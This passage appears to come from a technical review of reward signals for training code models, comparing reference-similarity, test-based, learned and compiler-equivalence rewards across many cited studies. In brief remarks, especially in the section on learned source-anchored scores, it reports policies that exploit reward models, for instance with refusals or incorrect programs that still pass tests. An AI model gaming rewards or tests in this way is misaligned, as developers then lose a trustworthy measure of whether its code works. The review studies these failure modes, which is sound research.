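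A patch can also contain less than the full fix. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of security flaws that took several patches to fix, describes a flaw in XFS, a Linux file system. The first patch added a check on a maximum value, and the complete fix came 18 days later. The study also describes first patches that introduced new bugs. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that the second patch in the Linux kernel tended to be smaller than the first, so an incomplete reference may still show a model most of the repair.

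How often patches are incomplete is uncertain. *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* (2026) reports that 45.7% of bug-fixing changes in Apache projects are incomplete, but it also counts 789 incomplete cases among 2,428 bug reports, or 32%. Both figures probably overstate the rate for ordinary fixes, because the dataset includes only bugs that developers had linked to an earlier issue that caused them.

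Some references are correct but too specific. A bug report for Django, a Python web framework, described a crash when someone enters an enormous number as part of a date. The accepted reference patch catches the error and returns the fixed text "0-0-0", which the report had not asked for. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), 13 of 15 AI systems instead added the error to an existing handler that returns the date as entered. The project's tests required the fixed text, so all 15 failed. Returning the date as entered is reasonable, but both the tests and a comparison with the reference patch penalise it.

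*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared AI-written patches with the developers' own by running both to find differences in behaviour. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that, of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, 260 (30%) behaved differently from the developer's patch on newly generated tests. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. A perfect check of equivalence to the reference would score all 77 as zero, although the researchers could call fewer than a third of them wrong. Some of the uncertainty comes from vague issue descriptions, which don't specify the correct behaviour.

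### What models learn from wrong references

The closest experiment on corrupted code references uses imitation, not rewards. In *Using Document Similarity Methods to create Parallel Datasets for Code Translation*, Agarwal, Talamadupula and colleagues (2021) trained GraphCodeBERT to translate between Java and C# on 10,300 pairs. They randomly mismatched a known share of the pairs. With 30% mismatched, scores fell by about 20 points, and beyond 70% the model did little better than one trained on entirely random pairs.

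They also use several automatic methods to pair the programs by similarity, which produces wrong pairs that look alike. The table shows the resulting BLEU scores.

| Pairing | Wrong pairs | Java to C# | C# to Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0% | 80.9 | 76.8 |
| Word mover's distance | 10% | 79.5 | 75.6 |
| Latent semantic indexing | 43% | 73.7 | 52.9 |
| Topic model | 53% | 60.3 | 47.1 |
| Random | nearly all | 6.9 | 2.9 |

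In Java to C# translation, a 43% rate of lookalike errors lowered the score by 7 points, much less than a 30% rate of random errors did. From C# to Java, lookalike errors lowered it by 24 points. A low rate of lookalike errors had little effect in either direction. But the researchers measured resemblance to the references, not whether the translations worked. Their errors were also whole programs in the wrong place, while the division mistake is a small fault that recurs in otherwise good references. A model can average out misplaced programs much more easily than a recurring fault.

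Agarwal and colleagues did use tests in a second experiment, where they trained another model on pairs of CodeNet programs that solved the same problem. For most language pairs, the model produced more working translations when they paired each program with the most similar solution than when they chose one at random. A reference can therefore solve the right problem and still be a poor training target if its approach differs from the source program's.

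There is indirect evidence that feedback from faulty references can make a model's translations less faithful. Self-debug, a method that lets a model revise its code after seeing test results, scored 92.5% on the uncorrected TransCoder data. *Explain-then-Translate* argues that some of self-debug's gain came from "over-correcting" to match faulty references and tests, since a faithful translation could not pass them. This is plausible, but nobody checked it by running self-debug on the corrected data.

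The reward experiments by Egashira and colleagues and by Zhu and Kang, described earlier, support the same distinction between scattered and shared errors, but neither study rewarded similarity to a reference program. The missing experiment is to put one fault, such as `/` for `//`, in a known share of references, train a policy on similarity to them, and count how often it writes the fault.

### Training towards a target that is often wrong

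In the study closest to that experiment, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded similarity to a target chosen from the model's own samples. They wanted code models to cope with badly written requests, such as those with typos. For each request, the model cleans up the wording and writes 64 programs from the cleaned version. The method groups programs with the same structure and takes one from the largest group as the target. The model then writes 32 programs from the original request. Half of each program's reward is for textual similarity to the target, a quarter is for containing code, and a quarter is for not repeating the prompt.

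Training raised the average share of problems solved by 3.0 to 4.0 percentage points for the three models tested, even though the targets often failed their tests. One reason is that the target was right more often than a typical sample. On HumanEval requests with typing errors, for example, 54.3% of the smallest model's targets passed, compared with 44.9% of its samples. Training towards the target therefore helps on average, but on some problems it trains the model towards a common mistake.

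The gains depend heavily on the exact reward. These are the smallest model's HumanEval results for three kinds of altered request:

| Reward | Typing errors | Replaced words | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.0 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Similarity only | 50.6 | 55.5 | 59.1 |
| Format and no repetition | 53.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| All three | 55.5 | 59.1 | 62.2 |

The similarity reward alone made the model worse on typing errors and gained only 0.6 points on average. The other two rewards together gained 1.0, while all three gained 4.5, which is surprising given how small the separate gains were. Yang and colleagues chose at least one setting by its score on the benchmark, and modest changes to others removed the gain. For example, giving the three rewards equal weight reduced the typing-error score to 51.8. The 2.5-point gain on typing errors is only four problems out of 164, so some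 of it may be luck in choosing settings.

The study doesn't separate problems with correct targets from problems with incorrect ones, so we can't tell whether training reinforced the model's own mistakes where the target was wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when many samples share a bug.

### Ways to count different correct programs

Variety is only useful here if the programs work, so a count should include only those that pass the tests. The count then depends on which programs are treated as different. For example, these five Python functions all correctly return the smallest number in a list: the loop used in earlier sections, the same loop with other variable names, a loop over positions, `return min(a)` and `return sorted(a)[0]`.

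These are five different texts but only four different syntax trees once variable names are removed. Yang and colleagues group programs this way. They replace the names with standard placeholders, write out the tree as text and treat programs with the same text as one. The method is fast and exact, but an unnecessary extra line creates a new tree. It can also split correct programs into many small groups, so a wrong program wins the vote for the target.

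The five functions use only two algorithms, because four scan the list and one sorts it. Counting algorithms is the most meaningful measure for many purposes, but someone has to judge whether two functions use the same one.

Researchers more often report pass@k with a large k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 10, the first still has 50% and the second has 99.9%. But pass@k measures how many problems a model solves within k attempts, not how many ways it can solve each one, so a model that always wrote the same correct program for a given problem would score 100%.

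### Variety before and after training

The critics' third claim has very little direct evidence. The experiments on PPOCoder, CTO, SWE-RL and Satori-SWE did not report counts of distinct correct programs, so they do not compare similarity rewards with test rewards on this point. The available results are pass@k scores, usually with a small k.

*Nemotron-Cascade*'s text-similarity reward changed pass@4 by about a point or less in either direction. In the closest study to a direct comparison, Mellgren and colleagues added similarity to a reward for correct answers, and the average share of problems solved within 20 attempts did not change. This is some evidence against a large loss of coverage, though their model could have solved the same problems in fewer ways. The one clear drop in the code experiments came from a reward that used no reference. Li and colleagues found a lower pass@16 when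 the reward gave partial credit for passing some tests than when it was strictly pass/fail.

A 2023 comparison shows why it is useful to test with large values of k. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* tested CodeLlama-34B and two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it using examples, not a similarity reward.

| HumanEval, original tests | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
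|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 52.0 | 82.4 | 95.0 |
| WizardCoder | 61.6 | 85.2 | 94.5 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.6 | 90.5 | 96.2 |

WizardCoder's lead of 9.6 points on a single attempt disappears by a hundred attempts, and Phind-CodeLlama's shrinks from 19.6 points to 1.2. Fine-tuning made the models much more likely to write a correct program on the first attempt, but hardly increased the number of problems they could solve within a hundred. The scores at a hundred attempts are close to the maximum, so this does not prove that the models lost variety. Reporting only pass@1 would have hidden this pattern.

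The formal analysis predicted a loss of variety, caused mainly by scoring error. The size of this loss in practice has not been measured, but it should be greatest where correct programs differ most from the reference, which in bug repair probably means larger fixes. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) found that the correct automatic patches that had least in common with the developer's were for bugs whose developer patches were larger and had more separate parts.

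### What variety is for, and when it is unwelcome

The most immediate use of output variety is in search, where a model makes many attempts at the same problem. If ten attempts each have an independent 20% chance of success, at least one works 89% of the time, compared with 20% if all ten are identical. SWE-RL depended on variety when it sampled 500 patches per issue, and its gain from the extra samples shows that similarity training had not made all its patches alike.

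GRPO training needs variety, since a policy learns nothing from a group of identical attempts. Some methods also reuse a policy's output as training material. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Code Translation with Weighted Multilanguage Exploration*, store translations that pass every test and use them as source programs for later translations. Their reward accepts any passing program, whatever its form, so a policy that writes varied code supplies varied sources.

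Variety also lets a model improve on the reference. One TransCoder function adds up the two diagonals of a square table of numbers. Davis points out that the Java, C++ and Python versions all visit every cell, although one pass along the rows would be enough. For a table with 1,000 rows, these versions take a million steps instead of a thousand. A reward for similarity to the reference would still favour the slow version.

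Tests can restrict variety too. When *Explain-then-Translate* asked GPT-3.5 to explain a C++ program before translating it, the model wrote more typical Python and sometimes dropped a redundant input. Programs that dropped the input failed because the tests still supplied it. Accuracy was 69.1% with the explanation and 80.8% without it, and the gap came mostly from such mismatches. Giving the model the required function heading removed the gap.

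For translation, at least, there is a good case for uniform output. An organisation moving a large system to another language may prefer one predictable style, because its staff have to check the new code against the old and then maintain it. Zhu and colleagues count matching names and similar logic as strengths of their collection. The CodeNet experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also suggests that models learn translation better from pairs that follow the same approach.

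But a developer can often get consistent code without training the model to produce less variety. Most models have a temperature setting, which controls how random their sampling is. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* found that CodeLlama-34B and both of its descendants did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. The same model can therefore write predictable code for a user and varied code for a search, as long as it can still produce more than one good answer after training. A reference written in a particular house style is still useful, because a low temperature won't make the model follow that style.

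## Rewards that do without a reference: results and failures

A reward based on tests doesn't depend on how a program is written, so `return min(a)`, `return sorted(a)[0]` and the loop from earlier sections all earn the same reward. In theory, tests should not favour one correct program over another, but they can reward programs that don't work, and their expected outputs can be wrong.

### What weak tests let through

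Wu and colleagues illustrate the danger with the array-minimum translation that passes because the first number in the test array is also the smallest. A faulty function that always returns the first number would pass a test on five different numbers in random order one time in five, and would pass three independent tests of this kind less than 1% of the time. A few more tests would therefore expose it, unless their writer always listed the numbers in ascending order.

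An incorrect program that passes the tests (a false pass) earns the same reward as a correct one. If a policy starts with 30% correct programs, 10% false passes and 60% failures, training with a weak KL penalty would produce about 75% correct programs and 25% false passes. A similarity score that ranked false passes above correct programs would do worse, but further training on the same tests would not remove the false passes.

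CoTran, the 2023 translator by Jana and colleagues, was an early attempt to get better feedback through symbolic execution, which follows each path through a program and solves for inputs that take it. In `smallest`, one path runs through the line `m = x`. Any input that reaches that line has a later number smaller than the first, so it exposes the faulty function.

CoTran also trained a second model to translate programs back into the original language. A round trip can hide errors that cancel out. If the first model turns `<` into `>` and the second turns it back, the returned program matches the original even though the translation is wrong.

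### Carrying tests from one language to others

The team behind CTO also built BootTrans, a code translator that learns from tests. Wu and colleagues describe it in *Bootstrapping Code Translation with Weighted Multilanguage Exploration*. BootTrans needs programs and tests in only one language. The team took 5,584 Python programs, with about eight tests each, from the KodCode collection. A rule-based converter, MultiPL-E, rewrote the tests in Java and C++ and failed on only 0.2% of them. A translation earns a reward of 1 if it compiles and passes every test, and 0 otherwise.

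At first the policy can train only on Python sources. When a translation passes its tests, BootTrans queues it with those tests and later uses it as a source program. A Java translation can then be used to train translation from Java to C++. Only translations made directly from the original Python enter the queue, which stops errors from building up along a chain of translations.

BootTrans also gives more weight to the target language that is doing worse. If two of eight Java attempts pass and six of eight C++ attempts pass, Java gets a weight of 0.75 and C++ 0.25. But with only two target languages, if some Java attempts pass and every C++ attempt fails, Java's weight is zero. The C++ attempts all have the same reward, so the policy learns almost nothing from that program.

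The table gives average accuracy over the six directions between C++, Java and Python.

| | HumanEval-X, before | HumanEval-X, after | TransCoder-Test, before | TransCoder-Test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.3 | 74.7 | 79.6 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 83.8 | 88.2 | 89.2 |

The HumanEval-X gains are much larger than those from any similarity score in the CTO experiments. CTO itself reached 77.7% on this benchmark with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a related model. The comparison favours tests over similarity scores, but it is only a rough one because the two projects used different training data and starting models.

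For the smallest model, failures on HumanEval-X fell from 351 to 249 out of 984 translations. Most of the drop came from misuse of library functions, which fell from 105 cases to 42. Logical errors fell from 74 to 54 and remained about a fifth of all failures. The gains from training on single functions carried over unevenly to whole classes. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of Python classes translated correctly into Java rose from 4.3% to 18.1%, while Java to C++ stayed at 1.1%.

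To measure the effect of having fewer tests, Wu and colleagues also repeated the smallest model's training with random halves and quarters of each program's tests. Average accuracy on HumanEval-X was 74.7% with all or half of the tests and 72.7% with a quarter, which is about two tests per program. Training with a quarter of the tests kept four-fifths of the gain over the untrained model.

Each result comes from a single run, and some translation directions changed erratically. The Python to C++ score rose from 60.4% to 65.9% when half the tests were removed, which is more likely luck than a benefit of having fewer tests. The benchmark averages only 6.9 tests per task, so it could also accept some wrong translations. Still, weak tests seem to do less harm in practice than the array example suggests, probably because most wrong translations fail on almost any input.

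Rewarding code for passing tests also lets the policy depart from the source's wording. Given a C++ function for the greatest common divisor, the untrained model copied the remainder operator `%`, while the BootTrans model used Python's `divmod`, which returns a quotient and a remainder together. The `divmod` version is more typical of Python but wrong, because it returns 2 instead of 3 for 6 and 3. One example is little evidence about variety, and BootTrans's results cover only one translation per task and don't count different correct ones.

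The team reran several rival methods, starting from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. CoTran averaged 64.0% on HumanEval-X, no better than the model's 64.3% before this training. The team explains that CoTran's backward translator learned from unfiltered output and so rewarded wrong translations that were easy to reverse. PPOCoder reached 69.2%, but the team had no reference translations and had replaced its reward with the share of tests passed, so this result is not evidence about similarity rewards.

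### Where the expected outputs come from

TransCoder's tests can fail correct translations because their expected outputs come from the references. Wu and colleagues suggest instead running the source program on generated inputs and recording its outputs. These tests have no reference error, because a faithful translation should behave as its source does, including any bugs.

When the task is an English description, there is no source program to run, so the tests' expected outputs usually come from a stored solution. For example, a test made by running the faulty HumanEval date-checking solution from the previous section on 31 December would expect `False`, and a corrected program would fail it.

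Filtering can make such faults harder to find. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* uses a language model to write tests for stored Python solutions and keeps only the tests that each solution passes. This discards any correct test that exposes a bug in the solution. The loss is harmless when the task is to translate that solution, but it would be a serious flaw if the same tests were used to evaluate programs written from a description.

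A faulty program can therefore distort a test-based reward only through its outputs on the tested inputs, so its loops, variable names and choice of algorithm have no effect. Tests address all three of the critics' problems: they eliminate the preference for resemblance, reduce inherited mistakes when the source supplies the outputs, and remove one cause of lost variety.

### Training from Python outwards

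Each test in *CodePivot* pairs input text with the text that the program should print, so the same test works in any language without conversion. The researchers had language models write the inputs, ran each Python program twice, and discarded programs whose output changed between runs.

*CodePivot* trains only on translation from Python into nine other languages, in the hope that the model will also learn the other 81 directions among the ten languages. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 2,000 translations per language, written by Claude Sonnet 4 and confirmed by tests. They then trained it with GRPO on 800 more tasks per language, using the graded test reward from the first section. The method needs no existing parallel data, but its fine-tuning stage depends on a stronger model to write some.

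Accuracy on 900 tasks translating from Python rose from 3.6% to 52.0% with fine-tuning and to 64.7% with the test reward. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 59.3%. Most of the improvement came from imitation during fine-tuning, and part of that was probably the model learning how programs must read and print data for the benchmark. The untrained model scored 1.3% from Python to C++, whereas a closely related version scored 57% on HumanEval-X in the CTO experiments. Longer programs may explain some of that gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

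The better evidence for the test reward comes from the 81 directions that start from a language other than Python. The model was not trained directly on any of these, yet the reward stage improved 80 of them and added 9.9 points on average.

### When test rewards fail to help

In *EffiReasonTrans*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the same kind of reward can fail to improve a weak model. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate 180 functions and write out its reasoning, kept 3,023 examples that passed checks, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them. Their reward combines the share of tests passed with a score for length. The table gives computational accuracy.

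| | Java to Python | Python to C++ | Average of six directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.7 | 26.6 | 41.8 |
| Reward training only | 50.9 | 25.5 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 71.3 | 29.6 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward training | 72.2 | 39.6 | 53.3 |

Reward training raised the score by 3.8 points after fine-tuning but lowered it by 1.3 points without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to explore usefully without fine-tuning. The drop could also have come from the training examples, which all came from only 180 functions, or from the length score, since the researchers never ran the test reward without it.

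The length score still uses a reference, the stored answer. A response shorter than the stored answer gets 0, one of the same length gets 1, and the score falls as the response gets longer. With a tolerance of 20% and a stored answer of 1,000 tokens, a response of 1,100 tokens gets about 0.5, and one of 999 gets 0. The score is meant to keep responses short and fast, but it penalises a correct answer for being more concise than the stored one. BootTrans tried this method on Qwen3-1.7B, using its published data, and accuracy on HumanEval-X rose by less than a point, to 65.3%.

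### Equivalent programs from a compiler

Compilers can automatically produce different programs that do the same thing. Many translate source code into a simpler intermediate language, such as LLVM's, before optimising it. A version optimised for speed can look quite different from one optimised for size, but the two should behave identically.

*On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding* (Wu, Ming and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called OORL. Its main reward is 1 for a translation that compiles and passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The method also trains the model to turn C programs into intermediate code, using 9,600 groups that each contain several equivalent versions and several altered ones that behave differently.

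For each version, let d be the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability. Training raises the average d of the equivalent versions above that of the altered ones, and it penalises variance in d among the equivalent versions. For example, two equivalent versions with d values of 2 and 0 have the same average as two with d values of 1, but their variance is 2 instead of 0, so only the unequal pair is penalised. Equal values of d leave the starting odds between two versions unchanged, as training with a perfect reward would for two correct programs.

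The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, then used MultiPL-E to test it on writing programs in eight languages and CrossPLEval, a benchmark they built, to test it on translation.

| | MultiPL-E | CrossPLEval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.1 | 51.0 |
| Tests | 73.6 | 58.5 |
| Tests and ordinary DPO | 73.5 | 58.7 |
| Tests and equivalent groups | 76.3 | 63.2 |

Training on equivalent groups raised translation scores 4.7 points above the level reached by training with tests, while ordinary DPO added almost nothing. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to the information about equivalence.

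The BootTrans team got a less favourable result when they reran OORL on Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 69.9% on HumanEval-X but fell from 79.6% to 75.2% on TransCoder-Test, with most of the drop in C++-to-Python translation. They used a smaller model and had to select their own groups of intermediate code because the original data were not public. The original gain may therefore depend on details of the model or data.

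The compiler groups also don't check any translation, so an incorrect translation that passes the tests still earns full reward, however well the policy handles intermediate code. *CodePivot* objects that the approach suits languages that can be compiled to LLVM, such as C, C++ and Rust, and needs a lot of data to teach a model the intermediate language. OORL is the only method here designed to treat equivalent programs alike, through its penalty on variance, but that penalty applies to intermediate code, and the researchers did not count how many different correct translations the policy produced.

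### Models that compare a translation with its source

A source-anchored model scores a task without using its stored translation, but CTO's network could still learn errors that recur in the reference translations it was trained on.

*Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation* replaces those examples with test results for all 600 directions between 25 languages. The researchers first built 184,626 programs that passed converted tests. They had the policy translate these into the other languages, ran more than ten million attempts, and labelled them as passes or failures, leaving out those in between. They then trained a network to score passing translations above failing ones for the same source. The network's score served as the reward during GRPO training, so no translation had to be run at that stage.

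This network processes the source and the translation together, whereas CTO's network turns each into a separate list of numbers before comparing them. Processing them together means the network can match an operator in one program with its counterpart in the other. It also takes more computation, because the network must process the source again for every candidate.

Accuracy for Qwen3.5-9B, answering without written reasoning, improved in every group of target languages:

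| | Popular | Mid-tier | Least used | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 | 52.4 |
| After | 85.6 | 72.2 | 43.3 | 66.0 |

Compilation errors fell from 4,222 to 2,538, a drop equal to over half of the extra passes. Other failures also fell, from 6,647 to 5,202, so the network rewarded more than valid syntax.

Some of the largest gains seem to come from correcting the model's habits. Ruby rose from 29.9% to 86.8% and Perl from 9.2% to 67.8%, and a model of this kind had surely seen plenty of Ruby already. Only 2.3% of the Ruby attempts used to train the network had passed, so a few good examples were enough. The reward could not make up for a policy that barely knew the language. Ada went from 14.1% to 15.8%, and Racket fell from 29.5% to 27.0%.

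The benchmark used the same test converter as the training data, which may have inflated the result. On CodeScope, an independent collection of whole programs in 14 languages, the same model improved by only 2.0 points, from 26.8% to 28.8%. With written reasoning turned on, it gained 6.6 points.

*Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* gives no results for the obvious alternative of running the tests directly during training, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using the learned score to simplify training. The network also learns to miss errors that its tests miss, because an incorrect translation that passes them enters its training data as a good one. A policy can also exploit a learned score. The researchers gave the lowest reward to very short answers and to answers without code, because refusals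 might otherwise have scored well. Their reward training lasted only 100 steps, which left little time for subtler exploits to appear.

### Choosing a reward

Masud and colleagues recommend execution as the main reward for code translation wherever tests can check behaviour. Other aims, such as speed, should count only for programs that already work. They cite Posterior-GRPO, which scores a model's reasoning only after its program has passed. This rule prevents a well-written program that fails from outscoring one that works. The rule would not suit similarity scores, which are safer for ranking programs that fail.

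Their advice changes when code is difficult to run. For completing a fragment that cannot run on its own, they accept similarity to the reference as the main reward. For repairing bugs in whole projects, they still prefer tests but allow supplementary signals that take less computing.

Published training methods also differ in the rewards they use. SWE-Gym and DeepSWE, two systems for fixing software issues, rely on tests, while NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* compares patches with human-written ones to avoid running the code. The 2024 report on DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found that a learned reward model worked better than raw test results for coding tasks. These three choices reflect different resource needs as much as different views about accuracy. The table lists those needs and the main risks.

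| Reward | Data needed | Cost | Known failure | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text or structure similarity | A reference per task | Very low | Buggy near copies outscore correct rewrites | Favours the reference's form |
| Monolingual semantic model | A reference per task and a trained network | Low to moderate | Misses small bugs; inherits reference errors | Should favour form less; not measured |
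| Source-anchored model trained on references | Matched programs for training the network | Moderate | Learns mistakes that recur in the references | Not measured |
| Source-anchored model trained on test results | Tests in every language | High at first, then moderate | Inherits weak tests; open to exploitation | Not measured |
| Tests | Tests and a safe place to run code | Moderate for functions, high for projects | False passes; no signal when every attempt fails | Neutral between passing programs in theory |
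| Compiler groups added to tests | Tests and equivalent intermediate code | Moderate | Does not check translations; mixed results | Designed to be neutral; not measured |
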